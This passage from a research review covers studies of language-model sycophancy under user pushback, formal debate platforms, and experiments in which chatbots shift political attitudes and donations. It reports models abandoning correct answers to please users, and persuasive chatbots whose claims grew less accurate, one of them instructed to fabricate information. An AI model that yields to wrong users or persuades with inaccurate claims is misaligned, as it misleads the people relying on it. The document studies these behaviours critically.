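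GPT-3.5 accepted 37% of the claims when the persuader used fallacies and 29% when it did not. GPT-4 accepted 67% and 37%, respectively. Since any helper might improve a message, Payandeh and colleagues also tried one that made the arguments more logical. GPT-4 accepted 28% of the claims from the persuader with the fallacious helper but not from the one with the logical helper, and the reverse was true for 0.83%. The difference was smaller for GPT-3.5 (17.66% and 10.5%).

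The paper's best-known figures are that fallacies convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often and GPT-4 69% more often, but the averages above give increases of about 28% and 81%. The averages also seem to include debates in which the model agreed almost immediately, since only 16% of GPT-3.5's debates and 20% of GPT-4's contained a change from disagreement to agreement. The helper's list of fallacies also included false information, which a model that can't look anything up may accept without making any error in logic.

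In the 2026 test by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, using a fallacy was no more effective than repeating the answer. The models endorsed the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations when the user merely repeated it, 12.9% when a fallacy preceded it, and 13.2% when an emotional appeal did. However, these fallacies were short scripted openings, while LOGICOM's helper could tailor a whole argument to the debate. The newer test also didn't compare fallacies with sound arguments, so it can't show whether fallacies are still more likely than sound arguments to persuade current models.

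### Unprompted answers and assigned positions

In all these tests, the models defended answers they had reached themselves, not positions assigned to them. Abandoning a correct answer after a weak objection is an error of judgement, whereas abandoning an assigned position is a failure to follow an instruction. In the second case, the objection may have been sound, and the new position may be closer to what the model would have said unprompted.

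In the debates in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), the model defends an assigned position while the user pushes back over five turns. The researchers count how long the model keeps its stance and how often it reverses. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up its stance in 16% of these debates, Claude Opus 4 in 28%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 88%. The two language models that labelled the debates agreed well (kappa of 0.88), so inconsistent labelling is unlikely to explain these differences.

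Most of these rates are far above the 1.3% at which current models gave up factual answers. But debate topics rarely have one correct answer that a model can check, so the topics may explain the difference better than the fact that the models were assigned their standpoints. A fair comparison would use the same model, standpoint and objections, and vary only whether the model chose the standpoint or was assigned it, which none of these studies did.

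Concession rates for assigned positions also depend on the instructions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), the prompt included the rule "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your stance". A low concession rate under such a rule mostly reflects obedience to the prompt. A model may also struggle to defend an assigned position because the position is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues assigned models to argue for correct or incorrect answers to reasoning questions, and note that some incorrect answers were hard to defend coherently. Conceding such a point may be honest, even though it usually loses a formal debate.

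A model can follow an instruction consistently and still give up its own correct answers under pressure. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B abandoned correct answers in at least 96% of conversations in which a user pushed a wrong one. When the same model acted as a customer-service agent, it was told to change an account's email address only for verified users, and it never broke this rule in 960 conversations with unverified users. The rule concerned an action rather than a position in a debate, but the result shows that a model's firmness about instructions is a poor predictor of its firmness about answers.

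### Yielding and stubbornness in newer models

Models seem to give up checkable answers less often than they used to. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models changed 46% of their answers after a bare "are you sure?". In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers after the same question and 15% to 34% after false claims by the user. The models and tasks differed, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The decline also does not extend to assigned positions, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 yielded far more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

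A lower rate of yielding could also mean that models have become more stubborn. Basta and colleagues tested for this by having users push right answers as well as wrong ones. They used two measures from signal detection theory, where H is the share of concessions when the user is right and F the share when the user is wrong:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A high d′ means the model concedes mainly to users who are right, and a negative bias means it concedes readily to everyone. For example, a model that concedes to 80% of users who are right and 25% of those who are wrong has a d′ of 1.5 and a bias near zero. If those rates were 90% and 70%, its d′ would be only 0.8 and its bias −0.9.

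GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were best at telling right users from wrong ones, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, and conceded to wrong users in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models had a d′ below 0.9. Llama conceded to everyone so often that the researchers could not estimate its d′ reliably. When users cited a textbook the models could not consult, five of the seven models conceded more readily, and four of them became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. Stronger wording had little effect on most models but made the GPT-6 models concede less.

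Newer models still yield in longer, more personal conversations. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a simulated user who adapted to their replies. On average, the models gave in to pressure in 33% of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy. The everyday rate is probably lower because of how the researchers chose their scenarios. They drafted them in pairs, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed only one scenario in a pair, they kept the one it failed.

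The judge in that study did not mark any model down for ignoring valid new evidence. But it scored each conversation by looking for the strongest sentence that favoured the user, and a reply that rejects good evidence may not contain one. Shapira and colleagues found clearer signs of stubbornness. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the answer came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted it in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, although half of the suggested answers were correct. Both models are from the same generation, so the comparison does not show that stubbornness has grown over time.

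Attempts to reduce sycophancy can make models stubborn. Basta and colleagues told models to change an answer only if re-examination or checkable evidence supported the change. When users claimed authority, this instruction cut Llama's rate of conceding to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the rate of conceding to right users from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna conceded less to both and became no better at telling them apart. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist unsupported objections. On one set of fact-checking questions, its rate of abandoning correct answers fell by 33 percentage points, but its rate of correcting wrong answers when shown good evidence fell by about 50 points.

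## Debates judged by formal rules and by readers

A chatbot can use bad arguments and still hold its position against every objection and convince its readers. To find out whether this happens, researchers need a measure of argument quality that does not depend on how convincing a text sounds. One candidate is the formal persuasion dialogue, a debate with strict rules for what each side may say at each point and what counts as losing.

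### Six moves and two ways to lose

Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, lists the most common moves in such systems and the usual replies to them.

| Move | What the speaker does | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Asserts a statement | Why, concede, or claim the opposite |
| Why | Asks for reasons | Since, or retract |
| Since | Gives reasons | Why or concede, about one of the reasons |
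| Question | Asks whether the other side accepts a statement | Claim it, claim the opposite, or decline to take a position |
| Concede | Accepts a statement by the other side | None |
| Retract | Withdraws a statement | None |

The rules also require a running record of each side's commitments, meaning the statements it has publicly accepted. Claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the speaker's record, giving reasons adds the reasons, and retracting a statement removes it. Asking why a statement is true doesn't change the record. The record need not match anyone's beliefs, and Prakken mentions a defendant who maintains their innocence in court while knowing they are guilty.

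The next table follows a shortened version of Prakken's own example, in which Paul and Olga disagree about Paul's car.

| Move | Paul's commitments | Olga's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paul claims that his car is safe | Safe | None |
| 2. Olga asks why | Safe | None |
| 3. Paul gives a reason: it has an airbag | Safe, airbag | None |
| 4. Olga concedes that it has an airbag | Safe, airbag | Airbag |
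| 5. Olga argues that it is not safe, since its top speed is very high | Safe, airbag | Airbag, high top speed, not safe |
| 6. Paul retracts his claim that the car is safe | Airbag | Airbag, high top speed, not safe |

Paul loses because he has withdrawn the claim he set out to defend, that the car was safe. Olga would have lost if she had conceded that claim. Conceding that it had an airbag did not hurt her position, since the airbag was only one of Paul's reasons for the claim.

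Nobody judged whether Olga's argument was good. Paul could have stayed in the debate with the undercutter that a high top speed matters little if he drives slowly. Prakken calls this type of dialogue "pure persuasion", because the result depends only on the two sides' positions and commitments. In a trial, by contrast, a court can convict a defendant who never stops pleading innocence. In pure persuasion, a debater with hopeless arguments can avoid defeat by never giving in. Some systems allow a debater to ask "why" after every reason, without end.

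### Students and models on one platform

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a debating platform called PERSUASIO on these rules. They used it to compare 13 computer science undergraduates from the University of Liverpool with nine language model set-ups. The platform hosted 192 debates: 144 between two models, 36 between a student and a model, and 12 between two students. The students did not know whether they were facing a person or a model.

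All the debates were about the trade-offs of government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. Each debater argued an assigned left-wing or right-wing position. The first speaker opened with a one-sentence claim, which the second speaker had to oppose. After that, each turn could contain up to five sentences. A debater won if the opponent conceded the debater's opening claim or retracted their own. If neither happened within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a student took part, the debate ended in a draw.

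The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. In the basic set-up, one prompt explained the rules and asked for a persuasive reply. In the staged set-up, a series of prompts had the model work out which moves the rules allowed, write three candidate sentences for each, choose the most persuasive ones and remove repetition. The third set-up added retrieval, in which the program looked up political arguments in a database and gave them to the model as examples.

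Robinson and colleagues measured how persuasive the debaters seemed to readers by showing 3,234 people in the UK pairs of four-turn excerpts, each pair drawn from two different debates. Speaker A defended the same political side in both excerpts of a pair, and the readers chose which Speaker A had argued more persuasively. Seven people judged each of the 1,386 pairs, for a total of 9,702 judgements.

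Robinson and colleagues turned these results into rankings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater a strength, θ. The probability that debater i beats debater j is

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Suppose two debaters have invented strengths of 1.0 and 0.2. Since e^1.0 is about 2.72 and e^0.2 is about 1.22, the first debater wins with a probability of 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.22), or 69%. Only the difference between the strengths matters, so 3.0 and 2.2 would give the same result.

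In practice, researchers know who won and estimate the debaters' strengths from that. Software finds the values that best fit the recorded results, counting a draw as half a win for each side. The method can rank two debaters who never met, as long as a chain of opponents connects them. Robinson and colleagues produced one ranking of what they call logical persuasiveness, based on the outcomes of the debates, and another based on the readers' judgements.

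### The two rankings

| Debater | Rank with readers | Rank under the formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, stages and retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, stages and retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, stages | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, stages | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, stages and retrieval | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium, stages | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, basic | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, basic | 9 | 12 |
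| Readers' favourite student | 10 | 20 |
| Most successful student under the formal rules | 15 | 1 |

Readers ranked the nine model set-ups in the top nine places. Under the formal rules, a student came first and the readers' two favourites fell to 13th and 14th. For all three models, readers rated the set-up with retrieval above the basic one, but it did worse than the basic one under the formal rules. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' polish doesn't reliably come with sound logic, and that humans show the opposite pattern.

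Yet the models also did better than the students under the formal rules. Their average rank was 8, compared with about 14 for the students, who filled all of the bottom eight places. (The paper's text gives humans six of the top ten formal places, but its table shows five.) The formal ranking puts the model higher in 90 of the 117 possible pairings of a model set-up with a student.

The models could also be expected to fall somewhat in the formal ranking, because they held all of the top nine places with readers. As a group, they could only go down in any other ranking, including one full of random error. The formal ranking probably contains a lot of error, because the average student took part in fewer than five debates by the paper's totals, although its text says about six.

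The two rankings order 38% of all pairs of debaters differently, compared with about 50% for two unrelated rankings. They differ on half of the pairs of students and on 22 of the 36 pairs of model set-ups. Both rankings tend to place models above students, which accounts for most of their agreement. Within each group, the formal ranking may measure a skill that readers don't notice, or it may be mostly chance. Robinson and colleagues call their study exploratory and report no significance tests.

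### Why the models lost

Robinson and colleagues suggest that models argue less rigorously because they generate text piece by piece without planning ahead, and because preference training rewards fluency. They did not examine the lost debates to see what went wrong, so this remains a guess.

A simpler explanation may be that a side loses under the rules if it concedes or retracts, and chatbots often concede part of an objection before countering it, as ChatGPT did throughout the debate about the death penalty. Conceding a reason, as in "I accept that waiting lists are too long", should not end a debate about the role of government, but a program has to distinguish this from conceding the opponent's opening claim.

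In PERSUASIO, language models made this distinction. Each model labelled its own sentences, so its own labels determined whether it had lost, while GPT-4o labelled the students' sentences. In a test on 60 sentences, the three models scored between 0.60 and 0.62 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong labels and missed cases and is 1 for perfect labelling. Many of the errors were mix-ups between "why" and "question", which would rarely affect who won, but GPT-4o scored only about 0.77 even without the "why" sentences. The test also left out the decisive step of judging whether a concession applied to the opening claim.

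The staged set-ups may have been at an extra disadvantage because they wrote three possible concessions whenever the rules allowed one. This could explain why GPT-4o fell from 4th to 11th place when it worked in stages. But Grok 3 rose from 12th to 3rd, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The formal ranking is better evidence of which models conceded than of which reasoned well. A sycophantic model would lose under the formal rules even if its arguments were better than its opponent's, and a student who refused to concede or retract anything could do no worse than draw, provided that GPT-4o labelled the moves correctly. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how willing they are to concede, and that a neutral judge might have reached other verdicts.

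Its comparison of models and students is also incomplete, because the students debated only GPT-4o and Grok 3. Mistral Medium's formal ranks of 2, 5 and 8 come entirely from debates with other models.

### How far to trust the readers

Individual readers often disagreed about which speaker was more persuasive. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that resembles kappa but works for any number of raters, was only 0.19. The overall ranking was still stable because each pair of debaters received 42 judgements, so individual tastes largely cancelled out. Left-leaning and right-leaning readers ranked the debaters in nearly the same order, as did men and women. Of these groups, right-leaning readers came closest to the formal ranking, but there were only 447 right-leaning readers, and Robinson and colleagues warn against giving this result much weight.

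The readers' preference for the models is well established for these excerpts, but four turns leave out much of what makes an argument good or bad. Readers could not see whether Speaker A had contradicted an earlier statement or later abandoned the claim. They also compared speakers who had faced different opponents, some of whom may have been easier to answer.

The students were weak opponents. They had to type their arguments under a time limit, and some told the researchers that they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions.

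In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used stronger opponents. They entered Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, in 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. Llama won 51.2% of the debates and ranked 6th of the 21 debaters. The students' inexperience therefore probably explains much of the clean sweep in PERSUASIO.

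Llama generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, and the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. This supports the idea that models have a particular advantage in presentation, but not the idea that their arguments are worse in substance. The raters may have missed flaws in the arguments, since they too were judging by what they read.

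Newer models may do better against experts, but the evidence measures a different outcome, attitude change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots shifted people's attitudes 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the chatbots had to write at human length and speed.

### Evidence cards by students and by GPT

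A study of debate preparation looks more closely at the reasoning itself. In American college policy debate, students prepare "evidence cards". A card contains a passage from a published source, with the key points underlined and the words to be read aloud highlighted. At the top is a tag, a short title that states the argument. Wu, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate*, took 30 cards by students and had a GPT-4 model make new cards from the same passages. (The paper calls it GPT-4-turbo in some places and GPT-4o in others.)

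Wu and colleagues rated the cards on Aristotle's three appeals. They found no significant difference in credibility or emotional appeal, but the students' cards scored higher on reasoning. Almost all of the students' cards (97%) linked a cause to an effect, compared with 37% of GPT's. GPT's cards relied more often on generally accepted facts (47%, compared with 20% of the students').

A card may contain only the fact that a country is debating nuclear weapons. To turn that fact into an argument for the judge, the debater has to add what would lead the country to build them and what would happen if it did. By this measure, the students better understood the purpose of a card.

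The comparison, however, favoured the students in two ways. They had chosen the passages themselves, presumably because they suited the argument they had in mind. GPT's text for reading aloud also averaged only 24 words, compared with 67 for the students, which leaves little room to explain a chain of causes. The prompt had specified average lengths, so GPT may not have been free to write more. GPT's tags, which should be brief titles, averaged 71 words, while the students' averaged 16.

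ChatGPT's essays on care robots used causal arguments throughout, so the result doesn't mean that GPT models can't argue from causes. GPT may have been worse at the separate task of finding the causal argument in someone else's text and keeping it intact while shortening it.

### Taking part in a debate and analysing one

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, asked whether models that can sustain a debate also understand its structure. They collected 51 debates. In 10 of them, a person debated ChatGPT, and in 28 a person debated GPT-4 Turbo with a set of formal rules in its prompt. The remaining 13 were between models. The people chose their own topics, from whether cats are better than dogs to the legalisation of cannabis.

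The formal rules resembled those Prakken describes. Before each reply, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an interpretation of the user's position and strategy, then stated its own position and strategy. In early trials it sometimes challenged the user's statements one by one, so de Wynter and Yuan limited its questions and added rules for conceding.

People conceded in 10 of the 28 debates with the rule-following version, compared with 1 of the 10 with ordinary ChatGPT. But only 11% of its opponents said they had changed their position. A person may concede because they have run out of replies or patience, without changing their mind, which is another reason not to treat a formal defeat as proof of persuasion.

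It is unclear whether the rules helped GPT-4 Turbo win, because the paper gives conflicting figures. In one part, independent annotators judged the human the winner in 44% of the debates with the rules and 30% of those without, which would suggest that the rules hurt the model. In another part, the figures are 29% and 50%, which would suggest that they helped.

To test understanding, de Wynter and Yuan had five professional annotators read the transcripts without knowing that some debaters were models. For each argument, they judged whether the speaker gave reasons, whether those reasons were consistent and relevant, and whether the speaker had answered any counterarguments. They also scored each argument from −2 to 2 and named the winner of each debate. The annotators agreed very well about the arguments (an average kappa of 0.86) but much less about who won (0.41).

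GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Phi-3.5 then did the same task with the same instructions. None had an average kappa above 0.27 with the human labels. GPT-4o did best, reaching 0.61 on whether reasons were consistent and relevant. No model scored above 0.34 on whether a speaker had answered the counterarguments. The models also tended to label claims as having no supporting reasons when people had usually found some.

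The models also judged the debates differently from the annotators, who called 24% of them a draw, while no model did so in more than 4%. On average, the models chose the second speaker as the winner in 62% of the debates, compared with 37% for the annotators. The second speaker was usually a language model, so the models may have preferred machine-written arguments, or they may have favoured whoever spoke second.

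De Wynter and Yuan also checked how often each judge named as winner the debater to whom that judge had given more points. The annotators did so in 73% of their verdicts and the models in 55% on average, which De Wynter and Yuan take as evidence that the models reason inconsistently. But Phi-3.5 reached 71% even though its labels on three of the criteria matched the annotators' no better than chance, so this kind of consistency is evidently a poor measure of understanding.

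The 2025 version of the paper concludes that language models "do not understand the dialogue". In the version published in July 2026, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) say that the models cannot show comprehension of features such as argument quality, which is closer to what they tested. They used different models for debating and for labelling so that no model would judge its own arguments. They therefore never tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could analyse the debates it had taken part in. A model might also fail at labelling because it handles the required format badly, as Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 often did.

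The findings bear directly on PERSUASIO, which used a slightly later version of GPT-4o to decide what the students had claimed, supported and conceded. If GPT-4o often fails to detect speakers' reasons, it may also misjudge their concessions, and one such mistake could decide a PERSUASIO debate.

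## Experiments on which features of the conversation change minds

Researchers also measure opinions directly, because a reader's verdict or a debater's concession doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. In the usual experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a conversation with a persuader or to a control group, which may chat with a chatbot about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

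The attitude shift is the difference between the two groups:

attitude shift = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at 45, and the persuaded group finishes at 56 and the control group at 47. The persuaded group rose by 11 points, but two of those would probably have come anyway, so the shift is nine points. This is an average, so everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have changed sides while the rest stayed where they were.

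A study with a control group can still give distorted results, because only the participants who met a persuader know which answer the researchers might want, and some may give that answer.

To learn which feature of a conversation persuades people, researchers have to assign that feature at random. This is easy with the chatbot's instructions but much harder with a property of the text, such as the number of facts, because changing the instructions usually changes several properties at once.

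### Eight strategies and the number of claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 91,000 persuasive conversations between adults in the UK and 19 language models, about 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. For each conversation, a computer picked one of eight instructions for the model. The basic instruction was only "Be as persuasive as you can". Others named a strategy, such as storytelling, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values) or deep canvassing (asking about the listener's experiences and listening without judging).

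Instructing the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was most effective, shifting attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The next best strategy beat the basic instruction by 1.4 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing were less effective than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing may be at a disadvantage because canvassers usually share their own experiences and a chatbot has none. The basic instruction, which specified no strategy, still produced nearly four fifths of the largest shift.

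The researchers then had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a number known as claim density. Its counts correlated strongly (0.87) with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructions that produced more claims tended to shift attitudes more, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. The average correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.76, but with only eight instructions to compare, the true value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had trained for release.

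Another result suggests that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. They then had Llama models write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the listener the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about a third of a point. Unless each claim had a much larger effect in these conversations than elsewhere, the chosen replies must also have been better in some other way. For instance, their claims may have suited the discussion better.

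### The loss of accuracy

A language model with access to web search rated the accuracy of the claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. The share of accurate claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 78% with other instructions and 62% with the instruction to use facts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

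Inaccurate claims could have made the models more persuasive, or they could have been a by-product of making so many claims. To test this, the researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information. It became no more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The more informative result is that conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims.

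The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that the by-product may occur because a model that keeps adding information uses up the reliable facts and continues with weaker material. The figures are compatible with this. In the average condition, a conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, it contained 22.1 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. A participant in the most persuasive conditions therefore received about 15 accurate claims instead of five, and six or seven inaccurate ones instead of one.

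A model can become more accurate without becoming much less persuasive. When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasiveness hardly changed.

In the 2026 comparison of chatbots with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People's sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

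### Chatbots that may not use facts

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of facts by forbidding chatbots to use them. In their experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, voters rated their preference between two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. The main comparison was between voters who had heard the case for one candidate and voters who had heard the case for the other, with no neutral control group.

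With the usual instructions, these groups ended up 10.0 points apart in Canada and 9.9 in Poland, compared with about three points in a similar experiment before the 2024 American election. Each chatbot in Canada and Poland moved the people it talked to by about five points, in opposite directions, so its effect was about half the size of the shifts in the UK experiments.

When the chatbots were instructed not to use facts, the difference between the groups fell by 5.9 points (59%) in Canada and 7.7 points (78%) in Poland. The table shows how far each chatbot moved voters towards its candidate.

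| Candidate the chatbot supported | Usual instructions | Facts forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 5.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.2 points | 0.4 points |

Without facts, the chatbot arguing for Nawrocki moved people who already supported him 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski. Perhaps its vague praise made them suspect that there was nothing specific to say in his favour.

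This is the strongest experimental evidence that the content of a chatbot's case matters, because voters were randomly assigned to the version with or without facts. But the instructions for the version without facts also prohibited "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations", and any other strategy based on reasons. They omitted the usual instruction to address concerns and counter arguments, too. If a voter objected that a candidate had no experience, the usual chatbot would normally offer a rebuttal, while the restricted one could offer little more than an analogy or a change of subject. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of removing facts, reasoning and most replies to objections, but it can't show how much each contributed.

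The result is also less clear for votes than for preferences. In Canada, the chatbot for Poilievre won over far fewer voters when it argued without facts. In Poland, forbidding facts did not reliably change whom people said they would vote for in the first round.

Forbidding facts did not make the chatbots more accurate either. In Canada, chatbots forbidden to use facts scored 4.7 points lower for accuracy than those given the usual instructions, and in Poland the difference was too small to be reliable. The assigned position mattered more in the American experiment, where the chatbot for Donald Trump scored about 22 points lower than the one for Kamala Harris. Twelve other models showed a similar gap when answering the same voters. The chatbots for Poilievre and Nawrocki were also less accurate than those for their opponents, but by only about three and six points. A chatbot's accuracy thus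 depends partly on the position it defends, not only on how many claims it makes.

Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Knowing this may have made some voters more resistant and others more willing to agree, but this was true under both versions of the instructions, so it is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

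The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues consists of four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations, held between October 2025 and May 2026. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In the three experiments on attitudes, listeners discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a model or a person, without being told which. The researchers instructed the models to use facts, because that instruction had worked best in 2025. The control group chatted with a model about something other than politics.

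The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the most persuasive tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

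| Human persuaders | Attitude shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best workers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters comes from pooling three experiments. In the debaters' own experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human persuader.

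The researchers also estimated each person's persuasiveness separately. The best persuader, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, still 4.0 below the AI. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener's view. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards they made 54% more claims per conversation and wrote messages that were 19% longer. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (95% interval: −0.5 to 2.5).

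Claims may still matter, because the experiment was too small to detect the gain expected from them. The debaters had made so few claims before that 54% more amounts to only about 1.6 additional claims. At the 2025 rate of 0.30 points per claim, they should have gained about half a point.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The model had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. The researchers asked listeners about seven ways of encouraging a donation, and listeners rated the model above the canvassers on all of them, so the ratings don't show which one worked.

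Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When the researchers contacted listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The shift produced by human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Politeness towards the researchers should have ended with the session, so it does not easily explain even a small effect several months later.

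### What the length limit proves

Elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words per reply and began almost immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that had to write at human length and speed.

The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day. If p is the share of the conversations already completed, M the average length so far and E the debaters' average, the next request was

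requested length = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

For example, if the debaters averaged 51 words and the AI averaged 60 in the first half of its conversations, the researchers would ask the AI for (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words in the second half. The limit therefore matched the average length of replies, but individual replies could still be longer or shorter.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
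|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 | about 37 | – |

(The debaters' claim counts are worked out from the reported gain of 1.6 claims, or 54%.)

The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7). The AI's lead thus depended on writing more, or faster, than people can. Keeping people talking longer doesn't explain the lead, since the restricted version had almost as many turns per conversation as the unrestricted one.

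The researchers attribute the lead to the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims predicted 75%. In a separate analysis that included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims were more strongly linked to persuasion. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, no reliable difference remained between people and AI. The restriction also reduced listeners' ratings of the argument's strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well the partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven points.

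But the length limit changed much more than the number of claims. A reply of 55 words has little room for an example or an explanation, and if a listener raises two objections, it may have room to answer only one. The delay of a minute and a half before each reply also gives listeners time to think of counterarguments. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may have left less opportunity for this. The listeners' ratings can't show which of these differences mattered, since people who have just been persuaded will probably say that the arguments were strong, whatever persuaded them.

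The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, although the AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters fewer than five. The number of claims alone does not easily explain this tie. The researchers measure claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts the same. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If only the number of claims mattered, the debaters would have been about 3.6 points less persuasive than the restricted AI, a gap well outside the margin of error. The debaters may have chosen their claims better, or the rest of the conversation may have helped them more than it helped the AI.

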